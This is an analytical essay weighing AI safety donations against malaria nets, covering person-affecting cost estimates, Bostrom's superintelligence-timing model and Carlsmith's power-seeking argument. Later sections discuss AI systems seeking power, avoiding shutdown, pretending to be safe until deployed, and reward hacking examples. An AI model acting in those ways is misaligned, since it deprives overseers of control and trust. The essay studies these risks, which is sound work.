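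Yglesias also expects returns to diminish, but draws a different conclusion. He writes five columns a week, and writing more of them about AI would only bore his readers. He therefore does nearly everything he can about AI risk while spending very little time on it. He also gives a tenth of his subscription revenue to GiveWell's fund. He calls the choice between these priorities "a little bit fake". He has never heard anyone say they had a plan with a high chance of averting extinction and were only $75 million short. He also notes that new money for catastrophic risks came on top of money for global health instead of replacing it.

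This describes a columnist's position well, but our donor can spend the $1 million only once. If extra money for AI safety achieves as little as Yglesias suggests, the nets are the better choice. His argument supports dividing attention between the causes more than it supports giving money to AI safety.

### People who die before the catastrophe

Lifland multiplied the risk over a century by the eight billion people alive at its start. A commenter pointed out that this exaggerates the benefit for a donor who counts only those people. Many of them will have died of other causes before a catastrophe late in the century, and the rest will be old and have fewer years to lose.

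Gregory Lewis had raised this problem in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018). He started from a world population of 7.6 billion, an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5 years. If everyone died tomorrow, they would lose about 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total. A catastrophe some decades later would take far fewer years from the same people.

A simple model gives a sense of how many fewer. Suppose the remaining lifetimes of people now alive are spread evenly between zero and 65 years, which gives Lewis's average of 32.5:

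| When the catastrophe happens | Share of present people still alive | Average loss per person alive today |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 100% | 32.5 years |
| In 10 years | 85% | 23.3 years |
| In 30 years | 54% | 9.4 years |
| In 50 years | 23% | 1.7 years |

If the catastrophe is equally likely in every year of the century, the average loss is only about seven years. Lifland's AI estimate then rises from about $12 to $53 per year of life. Nets cost about $75 per year of life if each child they save lives another 60 years, so the two estimates are close. A tenfold fall in returns would raise the AI safety figure to about $530, far more than the figure for nets.

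The size of this correction depends on AI timelines. If all the danger fell within the next ten years, the average loss would be about 28 years and the correction would hardly matter. People who expect an early catastrophe can therefore defend the short argument more easily than people who think the same risk is spread over a century.

The correction also depends on the type of person-affecting view. Some views count everyone who will be alive when the catastrophe happens, whether or not they exist yet, so the ageing of the present population matters much less. On such a view, planting a bomb with a thousand-year timer harms the people it kills. A donor who counts only creatures alive today must apply the same rule to farmed animals. Farmed chickens live for two years at most, so almost none of those alive when a donor gives will benefit from better cages.

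Lewis's estimate is much less favourable to reducing existential risk than Lifland's. He assumed a 1 percent risk of extinction this century, and that spending $1 billion every year would remove a hundredth of that risk. His model, which allows for uncertainty in these inputs, gives an average cost of $9,200 per year of life saved. He thought this compared well with what rich countries pay for additional healthcare, but poorly with the best global health programmes. For someone with a person-affecting view, reducing existential risk would be a good use of money but probably not the best one.

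The gap between the two estimates comes almost entirely from their assumptions about the size of the risk and the effect of spending. Lewis assumes that $100 billion lowers the risk over a century by 0.01 percentage points, while Lifland assumes that $3 billion lowers it by 0.1 points. Lifland's assumed reduction per dollar is therefore more than 300 times Lewis's, a far larger difference than any adjustment for ageing makes.

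### How much the future has to count

In the discussion of Lifland's post, Alexander questioned whether the calculation was relevant to real decisions. He didn't think ordinary people choosing between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages would consult a table of costs. But a perfectly consistent philosopher would have to answer many other awkward questions, such as whether an AI catastrophe would be partly good because it ended animal suffering. His own view rested on the simpler belief that human extinction would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths".

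This admission changes the argument, because someone who thinks extinction is worse than the deaths it involves is already counting something besides the people who die, such as future generations or the survival of human civilisation. Lifland replied that supporters of the short argument are more honest when they say so. Otherwise they may recruit people with a claim about present lives that doesn't support the conclusion.

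Treating extinction as worse than the deaths it causes requires much less than strong longtermism. The commenter from the 80,000 Hours newsletter thought a donor needs only moderate concern for the future to make existential risk the top priority, perhaps valuing future generations at 10 to 100 times the present one. If a donor values them at ten times the present generation, extinction is 11 times as bad as the deaths alone. Even if returns have fallen a hundredfold, the cost then drops from $37,500 to about $3,400 per life or its equivalent, which is less than the cost of saving a life with nets. Many people who have never heard of longtermism may care that much about future generations.

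The forum post *X-risk Mitigation Does Actually Require Longtermism* argues that the short argument can't avoid longtermism because the concept of existential risk depends on it. Its writer had earlier taken the opposite view. Extinction is easy to condemn for the deaths alone, but without mentioning the long term, it is harder to explain why permanent technological stagnation or values that can never change should count as an existential catastrophe.

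One reply to the post was that most of these outcomes would also be dreadful for people now alive. The answer was that many other things are dreadful too, and only concern for the distant future makes stagnation or lasting tyranny a top priority. That seems correct, but it affects the choice of projects more than the case for preventing extinction. A donor who simply wants to prevent deaths has reason to stop AI from killing everyone, but little reason to build a refuge.

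### MacAskill's warning about means and goals

MacAskill, whose book *What We Owe the Future* was being published at the time, replied to Alexander in the comments on his post. He wanted people to promote both ideas and see which caught on, but he preferred to emphasise longtermism (not strong longtermism) because it was closer to what he fundamentally believed.

He fears that people who hear only about the means will go wrong when circumstances change. Someone who gives up beef for health reasons may eat more chicken, which is worse for animals because a chicken provides so little meat. Environmentalists who learned to oppose nuclear power in the 1970s went on opposing it even though it is one of the best sources of clean energy. MacAskill thinks a movement built on fear of extinction could fail in similar ways:

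- Its members might ignore the possibility that humanity survives but uses AI to make bad values permanent. He thinks much of the future's expected value could be lost this way.
- People who learn how powerful AI could be, but don't care about future generations, might decide that the benefits to themselves are worth the risk and try to speed it up.
- If AI progress slowed, people who had joined because the danger seemed close might drift away to other things.

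Nanda had noticed a related problem with his proposal. A similar pitch in the early days of effective altruism might have produced a movement devoted only to global poverty, which would never have considered AI. He accepted this drawback because he thought the risks were very large and neglected.

A reply to MacAskill in the same thread argued that nobody will work on AI risk without first believing that AI is dangerous, so starting with longtermism means convincing people of two difficult things. It added that few people accept the danger and then choose another cause because they don't value future generations. This may be true of careers, where most people never compare costs per life. MacAskill's warning is more relevant to a donor, who may have to decide each year whether AI safety is still the best use of the money.

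### How people respond

Experiments by Schubert and colleagues suggest that Alexander's feeling about extinction is unusual among the public but normal among people who work to prevent it. In their British sample, only 23 percent judged extinction uniquely bad without prompting. The share in an American sample was 19 percent, rising to 39 percent after a reminder about the long-term future and 67 percent when that future was described as a utopia. Among Oxford students, the share rose from 37 percent to 77 percent for the utopia. But of 28 people who had named existential risk as their most important cause, 24 judged extinction uniquely bad without prompting.

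That last group was small, and the researchers recruited it partly through an effective altruism newsletter. The result also doesn't show whether the belief led people to the cause or the other way round. Still, it fits Lifland's suspicion that most people who prioritise existential risk aren't thinking only of present lives.

The researchers also tested why so few others agree. Among the British participants, 44 percent found extinction uniquely bad when the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people, and 47 percent did when it made people sterile instead of killing them. Sympathy for the victims seems to draw attention away from the future. The sterilisation result was weaker in the United States, where the difference could have been due to chance.

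More recent work casts doubt on how persuasive Nanda's 1 percent would be. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, report surveys from 2022 to 2024. The median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5 percent and the median Chinese participant at 15 percent. About three-quarters in each country said at least 1 percent. But when the researchers asked how high the chance would have to be for prevention to become society's highest priority, the median answers were 30 and 40 percent. These questions covered extinction from any cause, so they don't measure beliefs about AI.

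The answers also depended on whether participants had to compare causes. In one American sample, 63 percent agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority. In another, participants ranked eight issues, which is closer to the choice a donor faces, and extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, some participants first considered a risk to a city of one million people, which was meant to make the scale of extinction clearer. The exercise lowered the median probability they required from 20 to 9.5 percent, but they gave extinction no more priority over other issues than the control group did. In another experiment, participants took a 10-to-15-minute course in expected value. Their priorities didn't change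 either, and their median estimate of the risk was 5 percent, compared with 12 percent among people who hadn't taken it.

One explanation is that people's priorities are fairly fixed and don't follow from the probabilities they state. But the researchers didn't measure in any detail how much participants thought spending could reduce the risk, or how strongly they favoured people now alive. Someone who thinks extinction is quite likely but hard to prevent could sensibly put healthcare first.

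There is less evidence about how to word pitches. MacAskill reported that Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had tested several messages on educated members of the public and found similar support for longtermism and existential risk. One of the three most popular messages was about a good future for "the children of their children". The terms "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did better than "existential risk". None of the messages was about AI, but AI came last among about ten risks when people said what governments should prepare for. A commenter replied that two of the three most popular messages were mainly about danger, which would support Alexander's approach more than MacAskill's.

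These studies can help campaigners choose their words, but they don't show whether AI safety saves more lives than bed nets. Even if everyone in Coleman and colleagues' surveys had ranked extinction first, Lifland's $375 figure would still depend on a guess about what $3 billion can achieve.

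## Bostrom's 2026 calculation for people now alive

Nanda and Alexander counted the people an AI catastrophe would kill, but not those who will die of cancer or old age while waiting for cures that advanced AI might have found. Nick Bostrom includes these deaths in his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He concludes that if only people now alive matter, it is often worth accepting a high risk of catastrophe for an earlier chance of a much longer life. In *Astronomical Waste*, where he counted future generations, he had argued for accepting enormous delays to make humanity slightly safer.

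### What Bostrom counts

In the paper, Bostrom considers only the interests of existing people and leaves the analysis that includes future generations for another time. He also restricts himself to "mundane" considerations, which most educated people would recognise as ordinary once they accept that the technology is possible. He sets aside "arcane" ones, such as aliens, theology, infinite ethics, the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation. He thinks these matter but are harder to deal with and would obscure some simpler points.

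Critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to a risky operation for a heart patient. The patient may die during surgery but will die soon without it, and waiting for a better surgeon is also dangerous. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom told the journalist Steven Levy that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", in an interview quoted in Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*.

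### Launching now or never

Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have a roughly 0.07 percent chance of dying each year. If superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) kept everyone's risk at that level permanently, the average remaining life would be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years.

Suppose the only choice is between launching superintelligence today and never launching it, and that a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if:

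(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. Bostrom has said the result shows only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below that level, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. The limit depends on the size of the medical benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, it would be 33 percent.

### A worked case

The choice is rarely now or never, because safety researchers can use any delay to lower the risk. Bostrom's model of waiting has four assumptions:

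1. Before the launch, everyone has a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year.
2. The launch itself either kills everyone or succeeds.
3. If it succeeds, the yearly chance of dying falls to 1 in 1,400.
4. Each year of safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining launch risk.

In one of his cases, the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, to 45 percent after one year and 40.5 percent after two. The best delay is 9.4 years. Working through other dates on the same assumptions shows why:

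| Launch date | Present people still alive | Risk at launch | Present people who reach the longer life, on average | Average remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100% | 50% | 50% | 700 years |
| In 9.4 years | 79% | 19% | 64% | 910 years |
| In 20 years | 61% | 6% | 57% | 813 years |
| In 30 years | 47% | 2% | 46% | 668 years |
| Never | – | – | 0% | 40 years |

At first, another year of waiting removes five percentage points of risk, while one person in 40 dies before the launch. Later, the same proportional progress removes fewer points, but people keep dying at the same rate. The two effects balance when the launch risk has fallen to:

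(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and k is the rate at which safety work lowers the risk. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, k is about 0.105 and the answer is 18.6 percent. The starting risk affects only how long it takes to reach that level.

The constant death rate overstates the harm of waiting. One death in 40 would mean 200 million deaths in the first year, but the actual rate of 170,000 a day comes to only about 62 million a year. Most people now alive are fairly young and will die later. If their remaining lives are spread evenly between zero and 80 years, which keeps the average at 40, the best delay is about 13.6 years instead of 9.4.

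### How the best date moves

The next table gives the best delay for other starting risks and rates of safety progress. Most of the figures come from the version posted online, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The 31.4-year figure is a correction by a commenter who rebuilt the model and found a misprint.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
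| None | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

A higher starting risk always justifies waiting at least as long. Faster safety progress can lengthen or shorten the justified wait. If researchers make no progress, there is no reason to wait, and if they make very rapid progress, a short wait is enough. The longest delays come in between, when the risk is high and falls slowly.

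Discounting later years of life also favours waiting. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the best delays are:

| Yearly fall in risk | No discounting | 1.5% a year | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Never launch |
| 1% | Now | 3.0 years | 29.1 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 10.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |

Discounting matters most when safety progress is slow. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts as about 33 years, and one of 40 years counts as about 18. This makes a successful launch less than twice as good as no launch, instead of 35 times as good, and lowers the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice from 97 to 44 percent.

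Bostrom adds two adjustments. If life after the launch is twice as good as life now, the best delay in the worked case, with 3 percent discounting, falls from 11.3 to 6.7 years. If people also value each extra year less the more years they already have, the best delay rises to 8.4 years.

### The case for a late pause

Bostrom then separates the time before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists from any pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI arrives, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it to help them. In his examples, the risk falls at 70 percent a year for about four months, then at 25 percent a year for one year, and more slowly after that.

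Suppose AGI is five years away and safety work lowers the risk by 5 percent a year until then. The best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months if the risk is 20 percent today, 1.3 years if it is 50 percent and 2.2 years if it is 80 percent. If people could also bring AGI forward, the best plan with a 50 percent risk today would be to build it immediately and still pause for 1.3 years. With an 80 percent risk, bringing it forward would not help.

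Bostrom sums up his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI, then be ready to slow down during the final scaling up and deployment, when a brief pause could do the most good. He adds that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

The length of the pause depends largely on his assumptions. A pause of 1.3 years appears throughout his results because the fast progress ends at that point in his examples. He has no data on how quickly researchers could make an AGI system safe. If the fast progress lasted five years, the best pause could be much longer.

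Bostrom's safety tests make the launch date flexible. Developers should wait longer if a system keeps failing the tests and can launch sooner if it keeps passing. This works only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. It might come too early, move the work into military programmes or less cooperative countries, or turn into a permanent ban. If computer hardware kept improving during the pause, AI might advance dangerously fast afterwards. He most favours a leading developer giving up some of its lead to take extra precautions, but he thinks any such lead is now only a few months. A pause of 1.3 years would therefore probably require rivals to cooperate, which would bring back many of these dangers.

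### The medical benefits

Nobody knows whether superintelligence could stop ageing. In an interview after the paper, Bostrom suggested that a lifespan of 1,200 to 1,400 years might be "a quite conservative lower bound". IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* notes that neither the paper nor the interview offers clinical evidence for such long lives.

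In the worked case, if superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of bringing the full benefit and otherwise leaves lifespans unchanged, the average after a successful launch is 176 years, and the best delay rises only from 9.4 to 11.5 years. The average is the same if a tenth of people are certain to get the treatment and everyone else gets nothing, as some commenters feared, but then most people would share the risk without the benefit. If everyone gained just 20 years, the best delay would be 19.5 years.

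Other commenters complained that Bostrom barely considers medical progress without superintelligence. He does show that lower death rates would justify longer waits, and he agrees that a breakthrough against ageing could make it reasonable to launch as much as 50 years from now. But he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, so he assumes in his main results that it won't happen.

### Outcomes worse than death

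In Bostrom's model, a failed launch kills everyone instantly. One commenter thought it more likely that whoever controlled a superintelligence would use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The medical technology that could extend good lives could also extend terrible ones.

Suppose a failed launch led to 1,400 years of life as bad as life after a successful launch would be good. The highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice would then fall from 97 percent to about 49 percent, and the best delay in the worked case would rise to about 16 years. The assumption is extreme, but it shows that concern for present people alone can justify much more caution than Bostrom's figures suggest.

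### Children and descendants

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected, under the original posting of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that the calculation leaves out much of what existing people want, such as for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for family can also favour an earlier launch, since grandchildren may want one for their grandmother's sake even if she would accept a delay for theirs. This is a fair answer about living relatives, but it doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue, which he left for a separate analysis.

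Even a modest wish of that kind makes a large difference. The commenter who found the misprint supposed that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, the launch would come 11 years from now instead of eight months from now. People now alive could still expect about 1,008 years of life, down from 1,120, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 percent to 6 percent.

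Now consider someone who cares only whether humanity survives. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others, and tends to increase it if the risk from AI is comparatively low. Suppose other dangers carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, as the Stern Review assumed, and a successful launch would remove them. With Bostrom's rate of progress of a tenth a year, the best delays are:

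| Starting risk | Counting only present people's years of life | Counting only humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Now | 16 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 38 years |

Leaving out future generations therefore changes what the argument recommends as well as how strongly. At a starting risk of 5 percent, one donor would want to launch immediately and the other to wait 16 years, even though they agree on every fact. An earlier paper, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), pointed to the same conflict. It found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more.

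### Consent to the risk

Kulveit objected that in Bostrom's heart surgery analogy, a planner makes the patient's decision. Unlike a heart patient, who can refuse surgery, nobody can opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. Bostrom answered that working out the benefits and drawbacks of a choice doesn't settle who should make it.

Consent is a harder question because people's interests differ. Bostrom expects those who are old, ill or poor to gain from an earlier launch, while healthy young people would lose less by waiting. The best date on average can therefore be one that many people would reject. He suggests that giving extra weight to the worst off would usually bring the launch forward, but an earlier launch would still impose the risk on everyone else.

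Another commenter illustrated the difficulty with a deal that would certainly kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life. In the now-or-never calculation, this is worth the same as a 97 percent chance that everyone dies, but most people would find the deal monstrous. Bostrom replied that killing part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are the same. That seems right, but it also means a gain in life expectancy isn't enough to justify a launch.

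### Delay and safety research

Anyone who uses the short argument from present lives has to count the deaths that AI might prevent as well as those it might cause. If they use it to support a long pause, they have to explain why the added safety justifies the deaths from disease and old age in the meantime. They might doubt the medical benefits, fear outcomes worse than death, or expect safety work to be slow but worthwhile. They might also care about future generations, which the short argument leaves out.

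Our donor's choice is different, because safety research doesn't have to delay anything. In the worked case, if the risk fell by half each year instead of by a tenth, the best time to launch would be 3.9 years away instead of 9.4, and average remaining life would rise from 910 to about 1,230 years. Someone who accepts Bostrom's reasons against a long pause can still want to fund the research. But the prospect of longer lives doesn't give safety research a clear advantage over malaria nets, because a child saved by a net today would also have a chance of living to 1,400.

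## Long and short arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe

The calculations so far have assumed a probability of an AI catastrophe, such as Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1 percent or Ord's 10 percent. Joe Carlsmith derives his figure in detail, using an argument with six premises. Other writers think a few sentences are enough to show that the danger deserves attention, and they give only a minimum probability or none at all.

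### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He chose that date because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. He wrote the report at what is now Coefficient Giving, and *Essays on Longtermism* includes a later version.

His argument concerns AI agents that make and carry out plans and understand how gaining power over people would help those plans succeed. They also outperform the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.

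| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such agents at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build agents that won't seek power in unintended ways than agents that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some agents in use do seek power in unintended ways and cause great harm, such as $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
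| The problem grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The combined probability is about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised it to more than 10 percent, but he gave no new figures for the separate premises. Doubling the 40 percent for the difficulty of building safe agents would raise the combined probability to 10 percent, as would adding between six and twelve percentage points to each of the first five premises.

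Carlsmith assigns a probability of only 40 percent to the premise about the difficulty of building safe agents, although he thinks it would be very hard to make an agent that never seeks power in unintended ways under any circumstances. Developers need only an agent that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, and they can limit its abilities, monitor it and test it first. An agent might pretend to be safe until people put it to use, but Carlsmith isn't sure how common this would be, because the agent would need goals that gave it a reason to want to be used, and developers will probably look for signs of deception.

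Carlsmith also gives a 40 percent chance that serious harm would lead to a permanent loss of human power. A trillion dollars of harm is about six times the damage caused by Hurricane Katrina, but far less severe than the end of human control. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come first and to prompt product recalls, new laws or even worldwide bans on some systems. Nuclear accidents, for example, helped reduce the use of nuclear power in the United States. These corrections could fail if AI improved too quickly for people to learn from their mistakes, or if careful developers lost business to careless ones.

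Carlsmith calls his estimates "unstable". His overall estimate varied between about 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. When he entered low or high figures for every premise, it ranged from about 1 to 40 percent.

Carlsmith's conclusion is about humanity permanently losing power, which may not kill everyone. He treats extinction as only one way this could happen, although *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes his scenarios as ending in extinction. An AI system could also gain most of its power peacefully, for instance by selling useful services. A donor who counts only deaths among people now alive therefore also needs to estimate how likely such a catastrophe is to kill people. If half of these catastrophes killed everyone, Carlsmith's original estimate would imply a 2.6 percent chance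 of extinction. On Lifland's assumption that $3 billion removes a hundredth of the risk, saving a life would then cost about $1,500, compared with $4,500 for malaria nets.

That assumption about spending has to come from another source, because Carlsmith doesn't discuss which measures would reduce the risk or how they compare with work on other problems.

### How the number of steps affects the estimate

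The total probability depends partly on how many premises someone divides the argument into. People are often reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 90 percent can't get a total above about 53 percent with six premises, or about 28 percent with twelve, whatever the argument is about. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the "multiple stage fallacy".

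People may also estimate the probability of a later premise without imagining that the earlier ones have come true. If safe agents turn out to be very hard to build, and companies have strong reasons to use unsafe ones, serious harm is much more likely than it seems today. Someone who uses today's probability of harm will then get a total that is too low.

Carlsmith tried a version with only three premises, which he gave probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. This isn't an independent check, because he was used to thinking in six premises and tried to keep his figures consistent. Shortening an argument can also make readers overestimate the risk. If several things have to go wrong and the argument describes them all in one sentence, readers may not notice how much they are being asked to believe.

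A list of premises can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Scientists might build dangerous agents out of curiosity, even without a strong commercial incentive, or a less capable kind of system might seek power. Carlsmith adds a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out catastrophes that don't involve AI systems seeking power, such as people using AI to seize power. If those had a separate 5 percent chance, the total risk from AI would be nearly 10 percent.

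On the other hand, Carlsmith worries that he is describing "a very specific way things could go", and that such predictions usually turn out wrong. Also, most of the people he discusses this with are friends and colleagues who were already concerned about it. He tried to allow for both problems, but there is no way to measure whether he allowed enough.

Ord reached his 10 percent in only two steps, and the second is a 20 percent chance of losing control once the technology exists. Carlsmith's original figures give about an 8 percent chance of catastrophe once the agents are possible. Their dates and definitions differ, but their totals differ mostly because Ord thinks disaster is more likely after the technology arrives.

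### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), argue that the standard case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct it from two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is possible and would be beyond human control.
2. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. (Bostrom calls this the *orthogonality thesis*.)

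If both premises are true, a superintelligent system might have a goal that conflicts with human survival, and nobody could stop it. Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis if intelligence just means skill at finding ways to reach a goal. But they think a system could escape human control only if it had general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on its goals and change them. Such a system would seek rational and ethical coherence, so it might not keep an arbitrary goal. The two premises would then no longer support the conclusion.

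In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the debate, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini reply that people have often threatened large parts of humanity without this kind of self-examination. If general intelligence and dangerous goals can go together in humans, it is unclear why they couldn't in AI systems. They also point out that the argument doesn't need a single notion of intelligence, because a system is dangerous if it is good enough at the tasks that bring power. Carlsmith's first premise is about those tasks, so the charge of ambiguity weakens his version much less.

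An AI system could also understand a moral reason without acting on it. Carlsmith borrows the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of an AI system programmed to lose at chess. Making the system more intelligent wouldn't lead it to conclude that it ought to win, even if it learned exactly what people mean by "ought".

These are good replies to the claim that the argument is invalid. However, the orthogonality thesis is only that high intelligence and bad goals can occur together. That is not a reason to think developers are likely to produce the combination.

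### How much power an AI system would seek

The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which says that some intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources or avoiding being switched off, are useful for achieving almost any final goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

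- Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
- Many kinds of agent are therefore likely to pursue power.
- Many kinds of agent are likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently and catastrophically disempowered.

Thorstad thinks the case for AI risk needs the last claim, while the usual arguments support only something like the first. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

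A common response is that AI systems may not share these concerns. Training can reward the wrong thing. One system was rewarded for not seeing dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. A system can also learn the wrong goal from a narrow range of situations. Researchers trained one system to open chests with keys, and it went on to collect keys and ignore the chests.

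Thorstad objects that these were very simple systems, and that language models understand what people want much better. He asked GPT-4o what it would do if it were a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies and refused his suggestion of giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This shows that a model can recognise a terrible plan in conversation, but it is weak evidence of how a more capable system would behave during a long task. Thorstad also notes that a system with dangerous goals would have reason to hide them.

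His last claim is also stronger than Carlsmith's premises require. Carlsmith needs only some of the agents in use to seek power in harmful ways, and he allows the effects of many agents to add up. A few badly trained systems could be enough even if most behaved well. Someone still has to explain why even a few would go that far, and the tomato example doesn't do so. Bales and colleagues mention that people might give AI systems such goals on purpose, a possibility that doesn't depend on instrumental convergence.

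### Counting possible goals

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will tend to seek power. In the best-known result, Alexander Turner and colleagues measure an agent's power by how well it can expect to achieve a range of goals from its current state. For example, suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one state, or keep running and move to any of nine others. If we shuffle the rewards among the ten states in every possible way, shutdown has the highest reward in only a tenth of the arrangements. In the rest, an agent that wants the highest reward should keep running.

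Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, and that Turner and colleagues only conjecture that the first would lead to the second. Thorstad also objects that the result depends on how we count the states. Suppose we replace shutdown with 90 harmless, inescapable states in which the agent only counts sheep. A sheep-counting state then has the highest reward in 90 of every 99 arrangements. Either this change would make AI systems harmless, in which case the problem is easy to solve, or we can learn little about what AI systems will do by counting states.

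His remaining objection is that developers don't choose goals by shuffling rewards. Someone who would help an old lady across the road could instead rob, blackmail or murder her, but adding more crimes to the list doesn't make them more likely to commit one, because they didn't get their values at random from their upbringing.

The counting argument therefore needs a further premise about training. *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers* (Erhardt, 2023) argues that most possible sets of goals are hostile to human values, and adds the premise that gradient descent, the method developers use to train AI systems, is an unreliable way of choosing among them. Erhardt supports this premise with an analogy to natural selection, which "rewarded" our ancestors for passing on their genes but left us with other goals, such as wanting food and sex. The analogy gives some reason for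 concern, but developers can test a system and retrain it, whereas evolution wasn't trying to produce any particular goal. Counting possible goals can't show how reliable developers' methods are, so we have to examine the methods themselves.

### No agreed version

Erhardt wrote his version after the philosopher David Chalmers asked on Twitter in 2023 for a canonical formulation of the argument that AI will end in disaster. Yudkowsky replied with lists of considerations, but Chalmers saw "no clear central chain of reasoning" in them. Erhardt's version has 16 numbered steps, and he admits that not all of them follow logically from the ones before.

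The exchange shows that people who thought the danger was real hadn't settled on one argument, although Carlsmith had published a clear one, with six premises, two years earlier. Even *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which builds closely on Carlsmith, matches his premises to related but not identical claims of its own, including the extra condition that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

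Critics have been no more thorough. Swoboda and colleagues found that most objections to the idea that AI poses an existential risk had appeared in the media, and that Müller and Cannon's work was almost the only systematic academic criticism. Thorstad's paper helps to fill that gap, but for years the lack of published refutations was poor evidence that the arguments were strong.

Bales and colleagues conclude that it remains "unsettled" whether advanced AI systems are likely to seek power. They advise readers to treat the arguments as attempts to show that the danger is plausible rather than to prove it. They also suggest that both sides should say more about the goals AI systems are likely to have, since human intentions and training will limit the possibilities. This advice seems right, because a donor needs to know how often real training methods go badly wrong, and the most general versions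 of the argument leave that out.

### Short arguments

Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, tries to make the case with as few assumptions as possible. It can be set out as follows:

1. Humanity will develop superintelligence sooner or later, and it is reasonable to put the chance of this happening within five years at 1 percent or more.
2. The stakes are so high that we can't be confident humanity would survive for long afterwards.
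3. Even if AI develops more slowly, there is a credible danger that humanity will gradually lose control of its own affairs.
4. We shouldn't neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment.
5. AI risk therefore calls for urgent research and precautions.

Chappell supports the first premise by arguing that nothing in principle prevents superintelligence, and that we shouldn't assume politics will stop it. He gives no comparable support for the claim that humanity might not survive. "We can't be confident" could mean a 50 percent chance of disaster or a 1 percent chance. If the chance of superintelligence within five years is 1 percent, the overall risk is one in 200 in the first case and one in 10,000 in the second.

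Either risk might justify more research, but the difference matters to our donor. On Lifland's assumption about spending, saving a present life costs $7,500 if the risk is one in 200 and $375,000 if it is one in 10,000. Nets are cheaper either way. Chappell means his 1 percent as a minimum, so the true cost could be far lower, but the argument doesn't provide the higher risk estimate that a donor would need to prefer research to nets.

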